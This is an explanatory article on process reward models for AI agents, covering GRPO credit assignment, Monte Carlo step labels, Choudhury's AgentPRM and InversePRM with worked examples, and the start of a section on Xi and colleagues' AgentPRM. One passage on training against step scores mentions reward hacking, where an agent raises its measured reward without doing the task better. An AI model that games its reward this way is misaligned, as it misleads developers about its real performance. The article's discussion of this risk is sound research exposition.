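# Process reward models for AI agents: AgentPRM, iStar and the rule-based and judge-free alternatives

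## Scoring the steps of an agent: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a language model that acts in an environment over several steps. At each step it reads an observation, such as a web page or the reply of a text game, and chooses an action, which may include some reasoning before the command. A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained to score each step. Developers use the scores to guide an agent as it works or to train it. Researchers first built PRMs for mathematical reasoning and later applied them to agents. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) and *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) introduced separate methods that are both named AgentPRM, and *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) introduced iStar. Other researchers score steps without a trained scorer, using fixed rules or statistics of the agent's own attempts.

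All of these methods address credit assignment, which means working out how much each step contributed to the result. Most agent tasks give a reward only at the end. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem, puts typical attempts at 10 to more than 100 steps. In one software-engineering set-up, agents averaged about 64 steps and 131,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt. If such an attempt fails because of one wrong tool call at step 3, a final score penalises dozens of sound later steps as heavily as the mistake.

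### One reward for many steps

Write $o_t$ for the observation at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the action. The state $s_t$ is the history up to that point. The policy $\pi$ is the agent seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ in each state. The full record of one attempt is a trajectory, or rollout:

$$\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_T, a_T).$$

At the end of the trajectory, the environment returns an outcome reward $R(\tau)$ between 0 and 1, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training aims to find a policy that maximizes the expected outcome reward.

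Consider a small shopping task. The agent has to buy a red shirt in size M, and it makes four attempts.

- In attempt A it searches, opens a wrong item, goes back, opens the right item, chooses M and buys (success, 6 steps).
- In attempt B it searches, opens the right item, chooses M and buys (success, 4 steps).
- In attempt C it searches, opens the wrong item and buys it (failure, 3 steps).
- In attempt D it searches, opens the right item, chooses L and buys (failure, 4 steps).

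Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard training method for language models, works on exactly such a group of attempts at one task. It compares each attempt's reward with the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}.$$

Here $G$ is the number of attempts. Every action in attempt $i$ receives the same value $\hat{A}_i$, and training makes actions with a positive value more probable and actions with a negative value less probable. In the shirt example the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Every step of A and B gets +1, and every step of C and D gets −1. The detour in A therefore gets the same value as the direct route in B, and D's good choice to open the right item gets −1.

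These errors shrink as attempts accumulate. Even within this group, the click on a wrong item receives +1 from A and −1 from C, which cancel, while the click on the right item receives +1 twice and −1 once. Training on outcomes alone works because it pushes in the right direction on average, but the updates are noisy. According to Zhang, the variance of the training update grows in proportion to the number of steps that share one reward, so longer tasks need many more attempts before the useful part of the signal stands out.

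A group can also produce no signal whatever. If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, each reward equals the mean and every $\hat{A}_i$ is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how much a group contributes when rewards are 0 or 1. With $k$ successes among $G$ attempts, the update is the difference between the average direction of the successful attempts and that of the failed ones, multiplied by

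$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

This factor is largest for an even split and zero for a unanimous group. An agent with success probability $p$ produces a unanimous group of $G$ attempts with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At $p = 0.6$ and four attempts, that is about 16%. At $p = 0.05$ and eight attempts, it is about 66%, and nearly all of those groups contain only failures. On Big-Math, some 215,000 mathematics problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight. The share will differ for agent tasks, but by the same formula, hard ones will also often produce unanimous groups.

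Some evidence suggests that silent groups matter in practice. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between model performance and the share of problems on which every attempt failed. Weak models fail more problems anyway, so the correlation alone does not show that silent groups caused the poor performance. *DAPO* (2025) provides more informative evidence because it tests an intervention. Its training system discards groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups. Adding this step to an already improved version of GRPO raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50. However, discarding groups can waste a lot of computation when training agents, because each attempt may take dozens of calls to the environment. It also throws away differences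 between attempts that the outcome reward misses. For example, an agent might fail to buy a shirt in all four attempts but find the right shirt in two of them. A dense reward, which arrives at many steps, could distinguish those two attempts from the others.

### Action value, state value and advantage

Reinforcement learning has long had an exact notion of what a step is worth. The action value $Q$ is the expected outcome reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. The state value $V$ is the expected outcome reward from state $s$ before the agent has chosen. The advantage $A$ is the difference between them:

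$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R(\tau) \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right],$$

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\left[Q^\pi(s,a)\right], \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, $Q$ and $V$ are probabilities of success. A positive advantage means the action was better than the agent's usual behaviour in that state.

Suppose the agent in the shirt task always begins with the same search. On the results page, it opens the right item half the time and a wrong one half the time, whether it has just searched or has come back from a wrong item. On a wrong item's page, it goes back in two cases out of three and otherwise buys. On the right item's page, it chooses M in 80% of cases and L in the rest, and then buys. The success probability is then 0.8 on the right item's page, 0.6 on the results page and 0.4 on a wrong item's page. The advantage of a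 step is the success probability after it minus the success probability before it.

| Attempt | Advantage of each step | GRPO value of every step |
|---|---|---|
| A (success) | search 0; open wrong item −0.2; go back +0.2; open right item +0.2; choose M +0.2; buy 0 | +1 |
| B (success) | search 0; open right item +0.2; choose M +0.2; buy 0 | +1 |
| C (failure) | search 0; open wrong item −0.2; buy −0.4 | −1 |
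| D (failure) | search 0; open right item +0.2; choose L −0.8; buy 0 | −1 |

In D, the choice of size has a negative advantage and the choice of item has a positive one. In A, the wrong click has a negative advantage and the recovery has a positive one. The advantages in each attempt sum to the outcome minus 0.6, which is what the agent could expect at the start, so A and B both total +0.4, and C and D both total −0.6. This holds because the shop in the example responds predictably to every click.

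The detour in A does not lower the total, since the agent recovered from it fully. If developers want shorter attempts, they can discount later rewards, which Choudhury's definition of the action value allows. A reward that arrives $n$ steps later then counts for $\gamma^n$ of its full size, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the discounted reward at the first step is about 0.86 in B and 0.77 in A.

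In a real task nobody knows these probabilities. An agent rarely returns to the same state often enough to count successes, and $Q$ and $V$ change whenever the policy changes. A step scorer therefore has to estimate them, and methods differ mainly in what they base the estimates on.

### Step scoring in mathematics

The first large experiments with step scores used written solutions to mathematics problems. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked people to find the first major mistake in model-written solutions to grade-school problems, which gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether the final answer was right, then used each to choose among 96 sampled solutions per problem. The step labels were expensive and helped rather little on these easy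 problems. The share of wrong final answers was 14.1% with them and 14.8% without. Among solutions with correct answers, 3.5% contained a faulty step with the step labels and 4.4% without, a difference well within the disagreement between annotators.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) got a clearer result on harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They collected 800,000 human labels, which marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, on 75,000 solutions to competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. The resulting PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems when choosing among many samples. It beat both majority voting and an outcome reward model, which scores only whole solutions, and its lead grew with the number of samples. Because the two reward models had been trained on different sets of solutions, the comparison was hard to interpret. They repeated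 it with smaller models trained on identical data, using the large PRM in place of human annotators, and step supervision again did better.

Because such labels are expensive, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, generated labels automatically. They had a language model finish each partial solution eight times and checked the final answers. A "soft" label is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer, and a "hard" label is 1 if at least one does. They trained their PRM on hard labels and then used its scores as rewards to train Mistral-7B, whose accuracy on the grade-school problems rose from 77.9% to 84.1%. Training with an outcome reward model reached 81.8%, so the step scores account for a little over a third of the gain.

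Replacing human labels with the fraction of successful continuations changed the meaning of the score as well as its cost. A human annotator marks whether a step is correct, while the fraction estimates the probability of success after that step, which is $Q$ for the model that writes the continuations. This second meaning applies much better to agents.

### Why agents are harder to score

Few of an agent's steps are simply correct or incorrect. Xi and colleagues give the example of a web agent that clicks the wrong button and then uses the back button to return, with almost no harm done. They also describe an agent that must log in before it can post a comment, so it has to leave the comment page, a necessary step that seems to lead away from the goal. The labelling scheme of Uesato and colleagues would work badly here because it counts every step after the first major mistake as incorrect.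 In attempt A, that would include going back, opening the right shirt and choosing M.

Other steps cannot be undone. Once the agent has bought the wrong shirt, no later action helps, whereas a mathematician can cross out a line. The environment may also be random. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that in text reasoning the next state is just the old text plus the new token, so an action has one known result. Choudhury assumes that an agent's actions have uncertain effects which nobody can list in advance, but Xi and colleagues assume that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. Their assumption is reasonable for many simulated games and much less so for a live website.

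Randomness and hidden state also obstruct the automatic labelling that worked in mathematics. There, a program can sample continuations from the middle of a solution just by feeding the text back into a model. For an agent, it must also restore the environment, including anything the text does not show, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Zhang proves that when the recorded history omits something that affects the outcome, it may be impossible to tell from the logs even whether a step helped or hurt. The difficulty researchers address most often is the lack of a local check, which figures in the methods of 32 of the 42 papers that Zhang examined in full.

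Six test environments recur in the experiments on step scores for agents, and they differ a good deal in how forgiving they are.

- ALFWorld is a text game set in a household, where the agent types commands to finish chores such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet.
- WebShop is a simulated shopping site where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a written request, much as in the shirt example.
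- BabyAI is a small grid world where the agent follows simple instructions, such as fetching a ball of a certain colour.
- TextCraft is a text game modelled on Minecraft, where the agent combines materials by recipe until it has made a target item.
- VisualSokoban is a box-pushing puzzle that the agent sees as an image, and a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there.
- SOTOPIA places the agent in a role-played conversation in which each character has a private goal, and a language model rates how well the characters did.

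### Where a step score can come from

A trained PRM learns to score steps from data about earlier attempts. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sort the labels used in this training into human, automatic and mixed. Most of the agent methods considered here use automatic labels. Both AgentPRMs output an estimate of $Q$ directly. iStar uses an implicit PRM, a language model whose score for a step is the log of the ratio of its own probability for the action to a reference model's.

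A judge is a language model that developers ask to rate a step or a whole attempt. Special training for this is optional, so a judge can be used on a new task before anyone has collected attempts. Its ratings are only as good as its interpretation of the task. If it misses that the task requires logging in, it might well give a low rating to the click that leads to the login page.

Steps can be scored without a second model by using statistics from the agent's own attempts. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) describes a method, GiGPO, that searches a group of attempts for moments when the agent was in the same state and compares the actions it took there. All four shirt attempts pass through the same results page, so GiGPO can compare opening the right item with opening a wrong one. The method depends on attempts reaching the same state, which happens less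 often as states become more varied.

A rule-based reward comes from fixed code that reads the state and the action. In the shirt task, a rule could award a point when the selected size matches the request. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes PRMs, which predict whether a step is good, from programs, which check a stated condition and need no step labels. It also concedes that the merit of a single agent action is often unclear and has to be judged from eventual outcomes. For example, a rule can confirm the shirt's size but is little help in judging whether the search terms were well chosen.

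Rules and some statistical methods are judge-free, meaning that no language model has to rate the steps. The categories can overlap. For instance, a developer can train a PRM on a judge's ratings and get a scorer that costs less to run but repeats the judge's mistakes.

### Choosing actions and training the policy

Step scores can improve an agent's results without changing the agent. In best-of-N selection, the agent produces N candidates and a scorer picks the best. The candidates may be whole attempts, whose step scores must each be reduced to one number per attempt. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities, Wang and colleagues take the lowest step score, and Xi and colleagues use the score of the last step. Choudhury instead selects at every step. The agent proposes N actions, the PRM scores them, and the agent takes only the one with the highest score. On the results page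 of the shirt task, an accurate scorer would give 0.8 to the right item and 0.4 to a wrong one, so the agent would avoid the detour.

Beam search keeps several partial attempts alive. In Xi and colleagues' version, the agent proposes M actions for each partial attempt, the PRM scores them all, and the N best continue to the next round. An attempt that scores lower early on can still overtake one that scores higher, but every branch needs its own copy of the environment. Choudhury considers beam search impractical for agents because future states are unknown. Selection at each step avoids this problem because the agent commits to one action before seeing what follows. Selection among whole attempts needs no branching, but it does need an environment where N attempts do no damage, since an agent shopping on a real site could buy the same item N times.

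Scoring by $Q$ or by $A$ ranks the actions in a single state identically, because the two differ only by $V(s)$, which is the same for every action. The distinction matters when a search compares branches in different states, or when the scores serve as training rewards.

In training, the step scores replace the outcome reward or add to it, and each action then becomes more or less likely according to its own score. The trained agent can run without the scorer, which saves computation on every use. But training requires a more reliable scorer, because a bad score at run time spoils only one choice, while in training it changes the policy, which then visits states unlike those the scorer learned from. Pan and colleagues describe this as a demand to extrapolate. It can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent raises its measured reward without doing the task any better. Choudhury limits the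 drift by keeping each new policy close to the one whose attempts supplied the PRM's training data, and by retraining the PRM on fresh attempts each round.

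## AgentPRM with Monte Carlo labels

Choudhury's AgentPRM estimates the action value $Q$ of a step from the outcomes of the agent's own attempts. In each round of training, the agent attempts many tasks, a program turns the outcomes into a label for every step, a PRM learns to predict the labels, and the agent trains against the PRM. The improved agent then starts the next round.

Apart from the labelling, AgentPRM runs on standard software for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots against a model of people's preferences. This software normally handles single replies and cannot plan over several turns. But AgentPRM's score estimates $Q$, which already includes the expected consequences of an action, so the software can treat each step as a separate reply and train the agent to write replies with high scores.

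### Averaging the agent's own attempts

Write $\pi_{i-1}$ for the policy at the start of round $i$. It attempts the same tasks several times, so that some situations recur. A program stores the attempts in a dictionary whose entry $\mathcal{G}(s,a)$ holds every attempt in which the agent took action $a$ in state $s$. The label for that pair is the average of the rewards that followed:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}(s,a)|} \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{G}(s,a)} \; \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k.$$

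Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, and $t$ is the step at which the attempt passed through $s$ and $a$. This averaging over random samples is called Monte Carlo estimation. Choudhury then rescales the labels to lie between 0 and 1. If the only reward comes at the end, with no discount ($\gamma = 1$), the label is the fraction of the stored attempts that succeeded.

The four shirt attempts give the following labels. The state is the whole history, so attempts share an entry only while their histories are identical. The table leaves out the purchases of the right shirt because their outcomes are already certain.

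| Step | Attempts behind the label | Label | True $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A, B, C, D | 1/2 | 0.6 |
| Open right item | B, D | 1/2 | 0.8 |
| Open wrong item | A, C | 1/2 | 0.4 |
| Go back from wrong item | A | 1 | 0.6 |
| Open right item after the detour | A | 1 | 0.8 |
| Buy wrong item | C | 0 | 0 |
| Choose M | A and B, in separate entries | 1 | 1 |
| Choose L | D | 0 | 0 |

Opening the right item and opening the wrong item both get a label of 1/2, although opening the right one is twice as likely to lead to success. With two attempts through each click, such ties occur about 27% of the time, while the labels are in the right order about 65% of the time and reversed 8% of the time. With ten attempts through each click, the gap of 0.4 would be twice its standard error. Smaller gaps need far more attempts. If two actions have success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the same precision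 takes about 200 attempts through each.

Choudhury collected 10,000 attempts per round from a training set of 3,257 games, or about three attempts per game if spread evenly. Most labels after the first few steps must therefore rest on a single outcome, because the attempts have diverged by then. If the dictionary key includes the agent's reasoning, even attempts with the same commands will rarely match, because the agent seldom words its reasoning the same way twice. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in a related method by comparing only the commands.

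A developer can instead sample new continuations from every step, as Math-Shepherd did for mathematics. *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (2024) applied this to agents before AgentPRM. A fixed copy of the fine-tuned agent finishes the task $N$ times from a given step, and the average outcome becomes the reward for that step. Every step gets the same number of samples, however unusual its history. But the environment must return to the same situation before each continuation, and the number of runs grows with both $N$ and the length of the attempt. AgentPRM only needs whole attempts, many of them run in parallel, which Choudhury found much simpler than a tree search.

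*Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) reports a test of Monte Carlo labels on agents that repair faulty computer networks. After each action, a program could calculate exactly how far the network was from a working state. The researchers took 102 actions that had changed this distance and let the agent continue four times from the state before each action and four times from the state after it. With four continuations, the standard error of a state's value can be as high as 0.25, and halving it takes 16. The estimated values before and after were equal for 75 of the 102 actions, including all 19 that had damaged the network. Extending the procedure to every action in 30 sets of runs would have taken an estimated 6,000 GPU-hours.

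More continuations might not have changed many of those zeros. In 101 of the 102 starting states, the four continuations either all failed or all succeeded, so the outcome was nearly determined before the agent acted. If an agent is going to fail anyway, breaking one more connection does not lower its chance of success. Monte Carlo labels measure how an action changes that particular agent's chance of success, so a developer who wants to detect damage even when it doesn't change that chance needs a different measure.

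Other researchers try to extract more information from the attempts they already have. In *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show that valuing each action by one continuation can give the same decision positive credit in one attempt and negative credit in another. They match attempts on the last state, the action and the resulting state, which recur more often than whole histories. They then blend each attempt's own estimate with the average of its matches. The blended values ranked actions more accurately than single continuations did when tested against held-out outcomes, and they required no new attempts. Xi and colleagues use temporal-difference labels, which build on the estimated value of the next step and need fewer samples than Monte Carlo labels.

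### Fitting the scorer

The PRM is a language model that reads a state and an action and outputs a number $Q_\phi(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, where $\phi$ stands for its trainable parameters. Choudhury trains it with a soft form of binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{\mathcal{D}} \left[(1-\hat{Q}) \log(1-q) + \hat{Q} \log q\right], \qquad q = Q_\phi(s,a).$$

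$q$ is the PRM's prediction for a step, and the loss is an average over the data set $\mathcal{D}$ of labelled steps. "Soft" means a label can be any fraction, not only 0 or 1. For a single step, the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the label. If the PRM cannot distinguish between several steps, the best prediction is the average of their labels.

This averaging lets the method work with so few attempts per game. A label of 0 or 1 from a single attempt is a very poor estimate of $Q$, but a PRM trained on thousands of games can learn that, when the task is to heat a mug, taking it towards a microwave usually precedes success. The PRM pools evidence across games, whereas the dictionary stores each game's results separately. It can also memorise noise in the labels if it is trained on too few attempts.

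*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) criticises this kind of loss because it treats a success ratio from a few continuations as the true probability. The paper recommends training on the count itself, such as one success in two trials. This matters for AgentPRM because its labels are based on unequal numbers of attempts. If each pair enters the data once, the label for the search in the shirt example, based on four attempts, gets the same weight as the label for going back, based on one. Multiplying each term of the loss by its number of attempts would correct this, since the result is the ordinary likelihood of the observed counts.

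Choudhury also tried a pairwise loss. The PRM has to predict absolute values, but both training and best-of-N selection use it only to compare actions in the same state, and it may be easier to judge which of two actions is better than to put a number on either. For this variant, a program collects pairs of actions from the same state whose labels differ by at least a margin $\delta$. The PRM then learns to score the better action $a_1$ above the worse action $a_2$:

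$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(Q_\phi(s,a_1) - Q_\phi(s,a_2)\right)\right],$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability.

The two losses led to similar success rates with 70,000 attempts. Choudhury attributes this to the pairwise version having much less data, because it discards every state that the agent visited only once. The 17 steps in the shirt attempts yield only two usable pairs, which rank choosing M above choosing L and going back above buying the wrong item. The two clicks on the results page have equal labels, so they don't form a usable pair. Because the two losses used different amounts of data, this test could not show whether comparisons are easier to learn.

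### Training the policy against the scorer

The new policy should choose actions with high scores while staying close to the old one:

$$\pi_i = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\left[Q_\phi(s,a)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi(a \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{i-1}(a \mid s)\right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Taken one state at a time, this problem has a well-known exact solution:

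$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{i-1}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q_\phi(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the PRM has learned the true values on the shirt shop's results page, 0.8 for the right item and 0.4 for a wrong one. The old agent opened each item half the time. With $\beta = 0.2$, the new agent opens the right item 88% of the time, and with $\beta = 1$ only 60%. A PRM that reproduced the labels from the four attempts, 1/2 and 1/2, would leave the probability of opening each item at 50%.

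RLHF usually keeps the model close to its starting point throughout training. Choudhury instead keeps the agent close to the previous round's policy, whose attempts trained the PRM. If the agent moves far from that policy, it reaches states unfamiliar to the PRM. The PRM's scores also become outdated in familiar states, because each score estimates the chance of success if the old policy finishes the task. For example, if the shirt agent learned always to go back from a wrong item, the true value of opening one would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, because the mistake would no longer reduce its chance of success, but the old PRM would still score it 0.4. Updating both the reference policy and the PRM each round lets the agent change a lot over many rounds. Within a round, training too long against the same PRM makes the success rate level off and eventually fall.

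Choudhury updates the agent with online direct preference optimization (online DPO). The agent generates two candidate actions for a state, the PRM ranks them, and the update makes the higher-ranked one more probable relative to the other. The states come from the stored attempts, so this stage doesn't require acting in the environment. This saves considerable time when the environment is slow, but the agent gets no feedback from the environment on its new actions until the next round.

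### Results on ALFWorld

Choudhury tested the method on ALFWorld, the text game of household chores, with a limit of 30 actions per game. The agent and the PRM were both Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta. The agent first learned from example attempts through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given text, and then went through three rounds. In the best-of-16 results, a PRM also chooses among 16 candidate actions at every step.

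| Policy | Success alone | Success with best-of-16 | Average actions, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$, before AgentPRM | 64.9% | 67.9% | 14.9 |
| $\pi_1$ | 73.9% | 84.3% | 14.0 |
| $\pi_2$ | 85.8% | 88.8% | 12.6 |
| $\pi_3$ | 88.1% | 91.0% | 12.7 |

The improvement over three rounds is large, but the gains from individual rounds are less certain. Choudhury gives no error bars. Descriptions put the test set at either 134 or 136 games, but the percentages match whole numbers of games only for 134. With 134 games, chance alone gives each success rate a standard error of about three to four points, before any variation between training runs. The full rise from 64.9% to 88.1% is 31 more successful games, well outside that range, but the third round added only three.

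The gains from best-of-16 are uneven too. Selecting actions with the first PRM added four wins for $\pi_0$, whose attempts had supplied the PRM's training data, and 14 for $\pi_1$. Selection probably helped $\pi_1$ more because it only works if at least one candidate is good, and $\pi_1$, the better agent, proposed good actions more often. By the third round the gain was back to four games, though every step still required sixteen proposals and sixteen scores.

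Choudhury compared these results with prompted models from 2024, including GPT-4o at 65.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 76.1%. Those comparisons are now outdated, and prompted models are a weak baseline on ALFWorld anyway. In *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the much larger and newer Qwen3.5-397B solved 71.9% of the games with prompting, while a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 95.0%.

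A comparison with the same 3B agent trained on the outcome reward alone would have been more useful, but Choudhury considered this infeasible because the tasks are long and access to the environment is limited. Without it, the experiment shows that training against a PRM works, but not that it works better than training without one. Outcome rewards have since proved quite usable on ALFWorld. In the same tables, *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* reports that GRPO raised a 1.5B model from 4.1% to 72.8% and a 7B model from 14.8% to 77.6%. These models and their starting points differ from AgentPRM's, so the figures can't be used to rank the two methods.

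Du and colleagues reached 90.1% with a 1.5B model and 96.1% with a 7B model without training a PRM. They let the agent take a few actions, sample several continuations from the state it reaches, and credit those actions with the fraction of continuations that succeed. This is also Monte Carlo estimation, but each estimate is used directly for one update. But the method requires successful reference attempts and an environment that can resume from chosen states.

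Choudhury tested AgentPRM only in ALFWorld, which has become too easy for final success rates to separate good methods. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) found that methods given enough training approach the benchmark's ceiling and differ mainly in how quickly they get there. Websites and software projects have far more varied states than a simulated kitchen, so attempts would share even fewer entries in the dictionary, and the ALFWorld results are little guide to how well the PRM would work under those conditions.

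### Better exploration and a reference policy

The first round was the slowest. A weak agent rarely proposes high-scoring actions, and the PRM can only select from the actions it receives. Choudhury tried two ways of giving the PRM better candidates, with the same PRM and starting agent.

One approach was to change the states from which the agent practises. Half came from its own attempts and half from an expert policy's, so the agent spent more time in situations that a competent player would reach. Peak success in the first round rose from 73.9% to 82%. Du and colleagues extend a similar idea by starting training near the end of a successful attempt and moving the starting point backwards whenever the agent becomes reliable from there.

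The other was to add a few lines of instructions to the agent's prompt while it generated candidates. The agent was to form a strategy or a hypothesis, for instance about where an object might be, and base its action on that. Training then used the original prompt, so the agent had to learn the resulting behaviour without the added instructions. Success peaked at 84%. This option is more attractive because it needs no expert, although a two-point difference between single runs doesn't show that it is more effective. Both results suggest that the PRM was not what limited the first round, since training with it produced a much better agent once the candidates improved.

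A PRM trained on too few attempts is a separate problem, and for this Choudhury used a reference policy $\mu$, an existing agent of moderate ability. The label for a step becomes a mixture of the usual estimate and the advantage of the step under the reference policy:

$$\hat{Q}_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\, \hat{Q}^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\, A^{\mu}(s,a),$$

$$A^{\mu}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma V^{\mu}(s') - V^{\mu}(s),$$

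where $s'$ is the next state. This is a form of reward shaping, the practice of adding guidance to a reward. With $\alpha = 0$ the labels are the original ones, and with $\alpha = 1$ the agent learns only from the reference policy's values, which amounts to a form of imitation learning.

In the shirt example, suppose the reference policy behaves like the original agent and its values are known exactly. Its advantages on the results page are +0.2 for opening the right item and −0.2 for opening a wrong one. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the tied labels of 1/2 become 0.35 for the right item and 0.15 for a wrong one, so the correct click now ranks higher.

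Choudhury used $\alpha = 0.5$ and 10,000 attempts by the agent. Without shaping, the success rate started at 64%, dropped to 32% because noise in the PRM made the agent unlearn some of what it could already do, and then climbed again. With shaping, it rose steadily to 82.0%, compared with 65.0% for the reference policy. The estimate of $V^{\mu}$ came from another 70,000 attempts by the reference policy, so the method suits a developer who already has a large log from an older agent. With only 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate would probably be much noisier.

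### InversePRM: learning from demonstrations

AgentPRM needs an outcome reward to compute its labels. When nobody can write a reliable test of success, there may still be demonstrations of the task done well. Choudhury's second method, InversePRM, learns a PRM from these demonstrations through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. The reward should be high for the expert's behaviour and low for the agent's, and it has to adapt as the agent improves so that it continues to distinguish the two.

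Done naively, this would mean learning a reward, running all of AgentPRM to turn it into action values, and then starting again with a new reward. InversePRM avoids the inner run by using the relation between a one-step reward and $Q$. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next action, so

$$r(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\left[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\right].$$

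This identity telescopes, so summing the discounted rewards along an attempt cancels the intermediate values and leaves only the first. Any function $Q$ implies some reward through this identity. InversePRM can therefore learn $Q$ directly and adjust it until the implied reward separates the expert from the agent.

The training data consist of transitions, each with a state, an action and the next state. Those of the expert form a positive set $\mathcal{D}^+$, and those of the agent, from all rounds so far, form a negative set $\mathcal{D}^-$. For both sets, the current agent chooses the next action $a'$, because $Q$ has to describe how this agent would continue. With $\Delta_\phi = Q_\phi(s,a) - \gamma Q_\phi(s',a')$ for the implied reward, the loss is

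$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta_\phi)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}\left[\log\left(1 - \sigma(\Delta_\phi)\right)\right].$$

Choudhury prints the second term with a plus sign, which must be a slip. Minimising the printed version would raise the implied reward of the agent's transitions as well as the expert's, but the accompanying text describes an ordinary classifier that labels expert transitions 1 and agent transitions 0. After this step, the agent trains against the PRM exactly as in AgentPRM.

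With a perfect classifier, the implied reward of a transition is the logarithm of its frequency in the expert's data divided by its frequency in the agent's. Suppose a shopping expert always searches and then opens the right item, while the agent always searches but opens the right item only half the time. The search gets a reward of about 0, the right click gets about $\log 2 \approx 0.7$, and the wrong click, which the expert never makes, gets a strongly negative reward. Because the reward measures resemblance to the expert, an equally good route that the expert doesn't use would also get a low reward.

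Choudhury took 10,000 demonstrations from an 8B model that solved 91.0% of the ALFWorld test games. After two rounds, the 3B agent trained with InversePRM solved 86.6%. An agent trained only to imitate the demonstrations solved 63.4%, or 31 fewer games. Choudhury explains the gap by arguing that an imitator has seen only the expert's states and cannot recover once it leaves them, whereas InversePRM lets the agent practise and learn from its mistakes. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the same reason for inferring step rewards from expert reasoning instead of copying it. *rePIRL* (2026) also applies inverse reinforcement learning to PRMs for reasoning.

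The comparison with imitation is not quite equal because InversePRM also used 10,000 attempts by the agent. InversePRM itself needed no outcome reward, but its expert had learned from GPT-4o's feedback, which drew on information hidden from the agent. A developer without a strong expert would have to obtain one before using the method.

Choudhury also concludes that InversePRM needs far fewer attempts than AgentPRM. InversePRM led by 12 games after one round (82.8% against 73.9%) but by only one game after two (86.6% against 85.8%). The size of the saving is unclear because Choudhury attributes the same AgentPRM figures to 10,000 attempts per round in one place and 70,000 in another. If 70,000 is right, InversePRM's 10,000 expert demonstrations replaced a great deal of trial and error, but if 10,000 is right, the two methods made a similar number of attempts and InversePRM had the demonstrations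 as well.

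## AgentPRM with promise and progress

The AgentPRM of Xi and colleagues, published in November 2025 and then at the ACM Web Conference 2026, is a different method from Choudhury's AgentPRM. It is used mainly to guide an existing agent through a search, while Choudhury's learns from averaged outcomes and is used mainly to train an agent. The two methods also differ in their loss functions and labels.

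Xi and colleagues want a score to reflect both promise and progress. Promise is the chance of success after a step, which is the action value $Q$. Progress is the change in that chance since the previous step, which in the shirt task is the step's advantage.

### Where the idea of progress comes from

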